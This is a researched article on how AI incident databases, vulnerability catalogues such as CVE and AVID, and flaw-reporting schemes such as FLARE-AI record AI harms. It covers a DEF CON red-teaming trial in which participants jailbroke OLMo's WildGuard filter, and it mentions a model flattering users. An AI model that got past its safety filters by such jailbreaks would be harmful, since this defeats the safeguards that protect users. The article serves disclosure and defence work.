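# Sean McGregor on AI incident databases, flaw reports and security vulnerability databases

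## How harm events, risks and software vulnerabilities came to be recorded separately

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to causing it. A vulnerability database lists software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. The two are easily confused. For example, *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the poor fit between established vulnerability disclosure and AI, cites one of each in a single list as evidence of widespread vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

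Sean McGregor is a machine learning safety researcher who launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, serves as its executive director. Since 2022, McGregor and various co-authors have tried to work out which records belong in an incident database and which belong elsewhere.

### What a CVE entry records

The security catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), is much older. It began in 1999 to give each publicly known software weakness one shared name. Before then, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, security tools and databases could not easily exchange data about the same problem. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the list, and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors it. Each entry is deliberately brief, with an identifier such as CVE-2014-12345, a short description and references to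 fuller reports, but no information on risk, impact or fixes.

An entry typically starts with a private report. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, divides the process into phases. A researcher discovers a weakness and reports it to the vendor, or to a third party if the vendor is hard to reach. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The public then learns of the weakness and the remedy together, and users install the patch. Security practitioners call this coordinated disclosure. It delays publication so that defenders have a remedy to install by the time attackers learn of the weakness.

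The identifier is assigned partway through this process. The reporter requests it from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign identifiers, which is often the vendor itself. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority whose remit fits best gets the first chance to assign one. It decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, and whether it describes one or several (vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently should get separate identifiers). The record is marked "reserved" while the details are private. Once the authority discloses the vulnerability, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one affected product and the type of weakness. It must also link to a public account, because a CVE record may never be the first disclosure.

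The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and it prescribes no disclosure policy of its own. Coordinated disclosure and CVE are therefore separate processes, though they often happen together. If a vendor declines to number a publicly disclosed weakness, a higher body in the programme decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another authority to assign a number.

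The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies some of the information that a CVE entry lacks. Its staff add the category of weakness, the affected product versions and, if nobody has yet given one, a severity score. The score combines exploitability (how easily an attacker could use the weakness) with impact (what the attacker would gain or break). It is an estimate of what an attack could do, so a weakness that nobody has ever attacked can score very high.

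It is used to sort vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. At such volumes, somebody has to choose which vulnerabilities to work on. By April 2026, NVD had limited its additions to vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses, vulnerabilities in software it classes as critical, and those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of weaknesses that attackers have already used.

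### AVID and the wider meaning of "vulnerability"

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of a US non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, took CVE as a model but used the word "vulnerability" more broadly. Its first release held 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar described the vulnerabilities as high-level evidence of a failure mode, in line with CVEs.

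The two record types still stand. In AVID's *Database*, a vulnerability is a recurring failure mode, and a report is one documented occurrence with evidence attached. One early vulnerability, for example, is gender bias in the way the language model BERT completes sentences. The matching report gives a measurement of that bias on a particular metric, dated 9 November 2022. Reports come in four grades according to how quantitative the evidence is:

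- An Issue rests on a qualitative look at one sample or a handful.
- An Advisory is also qualitative but draws on multiple incidents.
- A Measurement has data and a metric.
- A Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

(AVID's "Issue" has nothing to do with the AIID term of the same name, which comes up below.)

BERT can produce biased sentences without being attacked. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts unintentional failures as AI vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, poor-quality datasets and a model's high sensitivity to small changes in input. CVE would exclude most of these, since its rules advise against counting behaviour without a security impact. The same FAQ says that the AIID holds case studies of failures in deployed systems, while AVID adds reproducible detail down to the model and dataset.

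AVID's older entries do not consistently separate vulnerabilities from harm events. Its vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 include an Uber autonomous vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a security robot that ended up in a fountain. Each of these events may well have a recurring failure mode behind it, but the records are titled by the harm.

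In 2026 AVID rebuilt its catalogue and narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, including open-weight models, closed systems such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar announced the change in *What's New in AVID*, explaining that many consequential failures now happen at the level of the whole system. The release added 277 reports and kept the older records as legacy entries. It added no vulnerabilities, and AVID will add none for now, because the community has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report published that July (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), still recommended establishing criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities.

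AVID has grown fast since the rebuild. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website, but by mid-March 2026 the numbering of that year's reports alone had reached 709. The first 58 reports of 2026 all restate existing CVE entries. Another 75 consecutive reports record tests of a single model, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct, with one report for each probe run by an automated scanner called garak. These 75 are graded Measurement, which doesn't require a result to have crossed any threshold. The growth is real, but it mostly reflects how easily software can now produce and file test results, so comparing AVID's total with a count of harm events would be meaningless.

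### Why the AIID records "incidents"

The AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its founder had to decide what to call the rows. McGregor (2026) reviews the candidate terms in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a May workshop at the US standards agency NIST. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harms such as deepfake fraud, so an AI database limited to them would miss a good deal. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" are, in the slides' phrase, "not event-y", because they refer to a standing condition that may lead to harm. "Misuse", "catastrophe", "recall" and "crash" are too specific. That left "incident", which refers to an event without implying whether anybody intended it.

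The short definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The current Editor's Guide specifies that the harm is to people, property or the environment. Because the harm need only be "alleged" and the AI system "implicated", the editors don't have to decide whether the harm took place or whether the system was to blame. One well-known entry, Incident 6, is titled "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter".

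The AIID held 6,173 incident reports in May 2026, according to McGregor's slides. A report is usually a press article, and several can describe one incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, published in April 2026 by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, gives the number of incidents as 1,460.

Neither number is a complete count of AI harm. Anyone may submit a report and human editors review it, but 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. The automated incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, had very different totals at the same time, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups news articles within a four-day window, so an event can appear as several entries if the press covers it again months later.

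### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AIID had more than 300 incidents, built from over 2,000 reports, and a backlog of submissions that did not fit its definition of an incident because they described something worrying but no harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second tier for these submissions, called AI issues. They left the definition of an AI incident unchanged and defined an AI issue as a harm, alleged against an AI system, "that has yet to occur or be detected".

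In a December 2022 blog post under the same title, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of headlines that fall outside the incident tier. The first said that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" able to press charges with 97% accuracy, but the harm event, which the post calls inevitable, had not happened yet. The second warned that deepfakes bring new risks to internet relationships, but lacked a specific case. The third said that slight changes to street signs could fool machine learning algorithms, but the vulnerability had "yet to be exploited". The three headlines describe different kinds of problem: a system with an error rate, a social trend and a laboratory attack.

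The paper's worked example is harder than any of these. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case in which a system misidentified a Palestinian before accepting the reports as incidents. McGregor and colleagues also consider the view that the system's mere existence already affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, so that harm has occurred even without an error. They note, however, that the AIID also requires that an incident would not have occurred without the AI system, and Palestinians may argue that the checkpoints' human operators would go on imposing harms without the cameras. Filing the reports as issues keeps them in the database while the question remains open.

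This works as an editorial solution, but the example shows that the boundary between the tiers depends on what counts as harm as well as on whether something has happened yet. The objection about human operators seems strong if the harm is the whole checkpoint regime, but weak if it is the scanning of faces, which plainly needs the system. The phrase "or be detected" also allows for misidentifications that nobody outside the security forces knows about. If any took place, the "issue" is a real harm event. In the blog post, McGregor and colleagues concede that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that a case meets the stricter criteria. This makes the database workable, but it also means that the same harm will tend to enter as an incident if it has an articulate accuser and as an issue if it does not.

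Even if every misidentification at the checkpoints came to light, recording each as a separate incident would create too much work. Each would take up an editor's time and need its own classification, and the people doing this work would soon fall behind. Variants address this problem. A variant is an incident that has the same causative factors as a known incident, involves the same intelligent systems and produces similar harms. The first misidentification at the checkpoints would be recorded as an incident, and later ones as its variants. The same rule would cover text and image generators, which can produce thousands of near-identical bad outputs. McGregor and colleagues also hoped that large collections of variants would serve as test data, since each variant records an input that led to harm.

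To make variants citable, the paper extends the identifier to the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. For example, AIID:12.3 refers to variant 3 of incident 12 in the AIID's numbering. A bare incident number, as in older citations, still refers to the incident as originally reported. The namespace identifies who issued the numbers. In 2022 only the AIID issued them, but the authors expected countries to build their own databases and wanted records to pass between them without ambiguity.

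Because variants group similar events under a single incident number, the count of incidents no longer shows how many events occurred. A system that misidentifies a thousand people adds one to the total, as does a system that misidentifies one person. The paper does not mention this drawback.

### The appeal to CVE

McGregor and colleagues present their two tiers as an extension of existing practice. They write that the definitions were inspired by CVE, which separates "an event (e.g., exposure of a web server hosting private data)" from a risk, the known vulnerability in the web server's library. According to the blog post, risks in computer security are vulnerabilities, while a security incident is an "exposure".

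CVE's own definitions do not support this. In August 1999 CVE's editorial board voted on definitions of "vulnerability" and "exposure", and it defined both as a "state in a computing system". A "universal vulnerability" is a state that any ordinary security policy would treat as a problem, such as one that lets an attacker run commands as another user. An exposure is a state that violates only some reasonable policies. The board's examples include running the *finger* service, which works as advertised but helps an attacker gather information, and unsuitable audit settings in Windows NT. Both terms describe states rather than events, and they differ in how many people would agree that there is a problem.

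By the time of the 2022 paper, CVE had nearly stopped using the word "exposure". The glossary in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, last updated in March 2021, defines "vulnerability" but has no entry for "exposure". The FAQ page still includes the question "What is an 'exposure'?", but the answer links to the definition of a vulnerability.

So CVE has one tier, and everything in it is a weakness. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that the NVD logged 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, and that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the ones AI discovered, the same rate as for the rest. If that rate held for all 45,207, admitting only weaknesses with a known attack would cut the list to about 600 entries. The paper's other precedent, aviation databases, does not fit either, because both of their tiers hold events. They separate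 accidents from incidents by whether there was injury, death or sufficient damage.

Much of the argument holds even on the loose reading. CVE strongly supports its central claim, that people should not need an example of harm before they act on a known risk, because CVE's authorities ask for reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists but not for evidence that it has harmed anyone. Security practice also records events separately from weaknesses. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, for example, uses CVE's numbers to list vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for cataloguing failures of AI agents, makes a similar division. It describes the main AI security frameworks as organising risks, vulnerabilities and techniques "rather than disclosed events", and makes links from its own event records to CVE optional.

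The backlog was enough to justify two tiers, even without support from CVE. The paper also argues that two tiers would help if a country began punishing companies for failing to disclose incidents, because companies could first report to the tier that does not presume an incident and argue about the classification later. The OECD, whose working group McGregor and colleagues were advising at the time, later defined incidents and hazards separately, and its monitor records both.

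A more serious problem with the comparison is that the lower tiers contain different kinds of records. A CVE entry must name an affected product and a type of weakness, so a reader knows what to patch or stop using. An AIID issue can be a newspaper article about worries over deepfakes and dating. Of the three headlines in the blog post, only the one about street signs describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and it doesn't name a product.

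The sense of "exposure" that CVE gave up would have suited the AIID's purpose better than the sense the paper gave it. In CVE's earlier sense, an exposure was a capability that behaves as expected and still breaks some reasonable policy. This fairly describes facial recognition at a checkpoint, and much else that people report about AI. The later concept of an AI flaw comes close to it, because a flaw is defined by the violation of a policy and requires neither a harm nor an attacker.

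## Reporting AI flaws before they cause harm

An incident database covers only harms and near misses, and CVE covers only weaknesses with security consequences. A lot of bad AI behaviour fits neither category when somebody first notices it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a separate record for such behaviour, called a flaw report. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

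### Intent and scope

Intent covers what a model is for and how well its developer says it performs. Scope covers its limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. Both belong in the model card, a public document describing the model. In one example from Cattell and colleagues, the developer of an image generator promises pictures free of demographic bias. If the generator then draws nearly all doctors as men, it has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it.

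CVE applies one definition of a vulnerability to all software, whereas the same output can be a flaw in one AI model and acceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive model card, with a base model that the French company Mistral released for other developers to adapt. Mistral's model card is sparse, so people reporting flaws have much less to compare the model's behavior against.

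This gives developers a reason to promise little. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify how many people are enough. Under their proposal, a reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the argument, and then whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the stated intent. The developer's decision isn't final, because a reporter whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data. The panel also protects developers, because a reporter with an agenda can pick samples that make a fair model look biased.

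### The DEF CON trial

The framework had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers had deliberately put unachievable claims in the model card to ensure that there were flaws to find.

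The judges assessed each report on three criteria: whether the problem mattered (significance), whether the data supported the claim (evidence), and whether the behaviour violated the model's documentation (consistency).

Many participants came from computer security, where one working exploit is enough to prove a vulnerability. That standard doesn't suit a language model, which normally generates text with some randomness and will sometimes fail even when it performs as documented. If a model card states a failure rate of 1%, somebody who tries 100 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and reporting that one failure gives the developer no new information. To demonstrate a flaw, the reporter has to show that failures are more common than the card states, or that they cluster in a recognisable kind of request.

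Cattell and colleagues make the same point with a spam filter. A report of a single missed email is of little use, but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. They make exceptions for outputs that a developer may consider unacceptable even once.

At DEF CON, reports were most often rejected for giving a single example of an already known type of failure. The event's software logged every prompt and response, so participants could not hide the attempts in which OLMo had behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

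During the first day, the judges split the bounties into two tiers, paying $50 for an interesting failure on a single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small bounty kept people interested, but it also attracted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety measures. Participants could mass-produce these, so at the end of that day the judges stopped paying $50 for them and required evidence of a more general failure.

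One security engineer started with single jailbreaks, was frustrated when the judges rejected them, won some of the small bounties, and was frustrated again when the rules changed. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer produced systematic demonstrations and earned a total of $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only one case, but it suggests that people trained in security can learn to write flaw reports if somebody teaches them.

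The model card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of language models, so participants had plenty to attack but little basis for deciding what counted as a failure. If a card doesn't list the uses or say how often the model should get each one right, the reporter and the developer can reasonably disagree about whether a wrong answer violates the card.

The card was more specific about WildGuard, a second model that screened out harmful requests and responses, and the vast majority of reports concerned this filtering. McGregor and colleagues attribute this focus to DEF CON's audience, who like to get around controls. The card's more detailed claims about WildGuard probably contributed too.

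Even with those claims, the judges often had to make judgement calls. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user wants it, or on the law and customs of the user's country. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected, a setting participants could not see. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the whole system as users encounter it, because its safety depends on how its parts work together.

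The trial tested the framework under favourable conditions. The Allen Institute wanted the reports, and its staff were there to help participants improve them. The judges came from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The trial therefore did not show whether an outside panel could overrule a developer that did not want to hear about a flaw.

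### Invented case law in three kinds of record

Two entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) show what a flaw report can add to an incident record. In Incident 541, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, used ChatGPT for research and presented court cases that did not exist. Incident 623 concerns fake citations that Google's Bard allegedly generated in the case of Michael Cohen.

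The Mata case is a straightforward incident. The AI Incident Database names OpenAI as the alleged developer and two lawyers as the deployers. It lists the lawyers and their client, Roberto Mata, as harmed parties, and attaches 58 reports. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running list of court cases with AI-invented material, records a $5,000 fine. A reader can learn from these entries what happened and who was harmed, but not whether ChatGPT was performing as its developer expected.

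A security catalogue such as CVE would have nothing to record. Nobody attacked ChatGPT, and the lawyers did not gain access to anything they shouldn't have had. (AVID's broader sense of "vulnerability" could include the behaviour.)

Whether there was a flaw depends on what the developer had promised. McGregor and colleagues ask whether the invented cases were an unfortunate but expected result of a known failure rate, or a sign of a deeper problem that called for disclosure. At DEF CON, a participant with a background in policy research found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card made broad claims that a reader could take to include legal advice, so the judges amended the card to rule it out. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, but the participants had not received that document.

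So the report changed OLMo's documentation without anyone first having to lose a case. McGregor and colleagues also say the amendment substantially reduces the likelihood of responsible users repeating the harm, which seems too strong. The amendment did not change how OLMo answers legal questions, and nobody measured whether it changed what users do. The lawyer in the Mata case told the court he hadn't known ChatGPT's content could be false. A warning might have helped him, but only if he saw it, and people who use a chatbot seldom read the model card.

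Before the amendment, an invented court case from OLMo contradicted the model card. Afterwards, the same output was outside the card's stated scope and so no longer a flaw, although it would do just as much harm to a client whose lawyer relied on it. The common-use clause is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires someone to count how many people use a model for legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which a developer allows every use until someone shows that it is unsafe. Under the alternative, allowlisting, a developer names the uses it supports and users treat the rest as unsupported. Allowlisting is closer to how safety engineers work, since they gather evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. McGregor and colleagues expect the best approach to combine the two, and suggest that a developer without the expertise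 to judge reports about a use, such as medicine or law, should consider prohibiting that use.

Some developers cannot plausibly disclaim the use in which their product fails. In August 2026, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) described court filings in which lawyers for the insurer State Farm had cited invented cases from an AI legal research tool. The maker of such a tool can hardly disclaim legal research, so it would be a flaw if the tool invented cases more often than its stated error rate.

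### One report for many recipients

A flaw report is not much use if it reaches only one affected company. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) noted that many researchers report flaws to only one developer, even when other firms' systems share them, or do not report them at all. Their piece introduced a paper by 34 authors that called for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

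FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) puts part of that plan into practice. It is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about a general-purpose AI system and address it to several organisations at once. The June 2026 paper *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues), which lists McGregor among its top contributors, explains the website's design and the survey behind it.

The survey compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and databases such as the AIID. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but most missed details that developers need. For example, most identified the system only by the model's name, even though a user can reach Anthropic's Claude through its website, a programming interface or another company's product, and a fault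 may appear in only one of these.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and reporters see only those that apply to their case. The consultation also led to separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because an AI behaviour such as flattering users may do little harm to any one person but a lot across millions.

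A reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the submission stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AIID gave any guidance on this.

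The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. If harm has occurred, the report is classed as a security incident if malicious use is possible and as a real-world incident otherwise. If not, it is classed as a vulnerability or a hazard. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients, such as the developer of the named model, a security coordinator like CERT/CC, and the AIID or AVID. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it privately. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

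Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly than the 2024 framework did, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, people can report a flaw without a precise model card. A developer that has disclaimed legal advice could still receive a report about invented court decisions, on the grounds that nobody expects a model to make them up. But somebody then has to decide which implicit policies count, and a model card at least provided a text to argue from.

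The form also requires less evidence than the DEF CON judges did. Steps to reproduce the flaw and statistical measures of it are both optional. This makes reporting easier, but it allows reports based on a single example, the kind the judges spent much of their time sending back.

### Hazard and vulnerability

Longpre and colleagues define both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference they give is that safety engineers commonly use "hazard", and security professionals "vulnerability", for threats to software.

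Taken literally, this means safety engineers and security analysts could share one record. The argument for a single form is good because a model that invents court cases has the same fault whoever reports it, and both professions would want to know the model version and how often the fault occurs.

The form does separate hazards from vulnerabilities by asking about bad intent, but that question is a weak filter for general-purpose AI, because somebody with bad intent could use almost anything such a model does. If a model invents a legal case, a reporter who thinks of a careless lawyer trusting it would label the behaviour a hazard, while a reporter who thinks of a dishonest lawyer using it to pad a brief would label it a vulnerability.

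A report's label affects who will accept it. Of the four developer-run forms in the survey, one each from Anthropic and Google and two from OpenAI, three covered only vulnerabilities and the fourth only safety incidents. None covered hazards, so a flaw with no attacker and no victim yet, the case the 2024 framework was written for, had no obvious place on any of them. FLARE-AI can address a hazard report to these companies, but it cannot make their staff take responsibility for it.

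Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from other flaws more strictly. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix must exist. The policy classes most other problems with model behaviour and safeguards as "behavioral flaws". Transluce uses coordinated disclosure only for security vulnerabilities. Invented case law would count as a behavioral flaw, even if a dishonest lawyer could misuse it.

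The boundary between flaws and incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. Longpre and colleagues count a real-world event as an incident if it results in harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas the AIID requires a harm or near harm. In their sample report, a researcher recovered hidden parameters of OpenAI models through ordinary queries. They classify this as a real-world incident, although they list testing as the method of detection. The AIID's editors would have to determine whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed.

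This does little harm while FLARE-AI only routes reports, because the same report can go to both a security team and a safety team. It would matter a lot if anyone used the four types to compare the number of vulnerabilities with the number of hazards.

### Adoption since the launch

Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps recipients sort and coordinate reports faster, and left both questions to future research. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The sessions helped fix confusing wording, but they don't show how many people would seek out the form on their own, because the participants had agreed to test it.

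The site opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), at that stage it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

The most substantial connection so far is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. Flaw reports can therefore enter the security system, but mainly when the flaw looks like a vulnerability. Neither Carnegie Mellon University nor Zhu and colleagues say how many reports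 have been received.

VINCE does not reach everyone, either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency and one of FLARE-AI's intended recipients, has been moving its casework to a separate platform, VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after 17 November 2026.

Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that schemes like this can be flooded with reports, many of them not serious. The DEF CON trial supports her concern. Its 200 reports kept a panel of specialists busy for two days, and the panel returned most of them at the first stage of review. FLARE-AI could multiply the work, because a weak report sent to ten organisations may need ten people to reject it.

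Chowdhury also said that reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations. The US government might provide it. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress on 18 June, would have NIST develop a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a national database of AI flaws, or for changing an existing database to include them. The committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, covers "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws", which is close to FLARE-AI's scope. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, describes a narrower programme, in which AI developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, whereas the people who found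 OLMo's flaws at DEF CON were outsiders.

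## Where vulnerability disclosure fits AI and where it does not

A security team that receives an AI flaw report needs to know how an attacker could use the flaw and which other products share it. Harm-centred forms rarely have a field for this. Vulnerability forms do, but they work best for a product that somebody can name, inspect and patch, and many AI models are hard to inspect and harder to patch. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues described both problems in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper from mid-2025. (The group has since put a different paper under the same preprint number, which dates from 2024, so a citation of that number can mean either one.)

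### What harm reports leave out

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents has 29 fields, but none covers the attacker or how easily somebody else could exploit the same weakness. In *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, published on the OECD's website on 25 August 2025, McGregor and Grosse explain that security teams need this information to decide when to disclose a weakness. A team can warn everybody if attackers already know about the weakness, but if hardly anyone knows, it does better to keep quiet until a patch is ready.

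One of their examples is a facial recognition system in a home security camera. It may harm people with certain features by failing to recognise them as human, and a harm report can describe that well enough. But people might also alter their features to avoid being detected. Then it matters how easy the alteration is, how many people know about it, and which other cameras use the same components.

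The opposite mistake is to demand attack details for every incident. In one AIID entry, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person, though nobody had attacked the camera. McGregor and Grosse warn that security professionals who insist on detailed attack documentation for such cases may obscure the facts that make incident reports useful to everyone else. They would rather the OECD add optional security fields to its framework, or let security teams run a parallel process that shares the common fields.

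In either arrangement, they want a clear way to pass a case from the safety side to the security side, because the first report may not reveal whether there is a vulnerability. The shirt incident, for example, was an accident, but anyone who reads about it could print a shirt with a neighbour's number plate on it.

### Seven differences from ordinary software

Bieringer and colleagues list seven ways in which AI differs from the software that CVE was made for. One is that a single model can have many uses. They give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green. In a car, this could mean driving through a red light, while at a shop's checkout it might mean charging a customer for the wrong apples, so no single severity score suits both uses.

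The setting also affects how hard an attack is. Someone who can send a digital image directly to the system can change its pixels exactly, but making such precise changes to a real traffic light is much harder. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports to record both a system's intended use and how people were using it, since the two can differ, as when a healthcare chatbot gives legal advice.

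If an attacker could make the vision system swap the two colours by putting a sticker near the light, the other six differences would complicate almost every step of disclosure.

**Secret models and data.** The carmaker probably treats its model and training images as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily check the report. Bieringer and colleagues suggest publishing a demonstration of the weakness on a substitute model, after an independent party has confirmed that the substitute reproduces it faithfully. Keeping the original model's owner anonymous would protect the carmaker, but drivers would not learn which car has the problem, and the main function of a CVE record is to name the affected product.

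Most models are vulnerable to most known kinds of attack, so a report that an altered image fools one more of them adds little. It would be more useful to report whether a sticker that fools one car also works on others, but there is no standard method for working that out. In *Securing AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders can usually tell whether ordinary software has a vulnerability without exploiting it. This seems less true of machine learning systems, which are more likely to be tailored to their users. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures include working exploits, which would help defenders test their own systems but would also help attackers.

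Any query to a model can go wrong. If a model answers 100 million queries a day and one in a million goes wrong, it produces 36,500 failures a year, too many for anyone to review one at a time. The proposed remedy is to group failures into "disclosure datasets" and to make reports machine-readable, so that software can check each report's quality when it arrives.

Bieringer and colleagues write that many existing defences don't provide security, though they may make an attack difficult enough to prevent an incident. This undermines the timetable of coordinated disclosure, because a reporter has no obvious date to publish if no patch is coming.

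AI flaws can be hard to trace to their source. The colour confusion might come from the training images, from model weights that the carmaker obtained elsewhere, or from the code that prepares the camera's pictures, and each could have a different supplier. With an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from, the reporter would at least know whom to contact.

The border between AI flaws and cybersecurity is blurred. An attacker could also break into the carmaker's servers and replace the model with one that gets colours wrong. That is ordinary hacking, but the driver would see the same result as with the sticker.

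Several of these are differences of degree. Ordinary software also has trade secrets, components from many suppliers, and bugs that matter more in one setting than in another. People who coordinate disclosures are also used to slow patching. CERT/CC's guide to the process discusses makers of internet-connected devices, who may have to physically replace a product to fix it and may never do so. The guide treats AI as another kind of product to adapt to.

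Shared weaknesses and the number of incidents are harder to handle through vulnerability disclosure. When many programs have the same bug, they usually share the code that contains it, and a fix to that code can spread to all of them. But two vision models can be open to the same kind of attack without sharing any code or training data.

### The case for keeping CVE

CVE already covers a fair amount of AI software. CVE-2023-25661, for example, is a vulnerability in TensorFlow, a software library for building and running models. Bieringer and colleagues mention it but regard such bugs as fundamentally different from weaknesses in a model.

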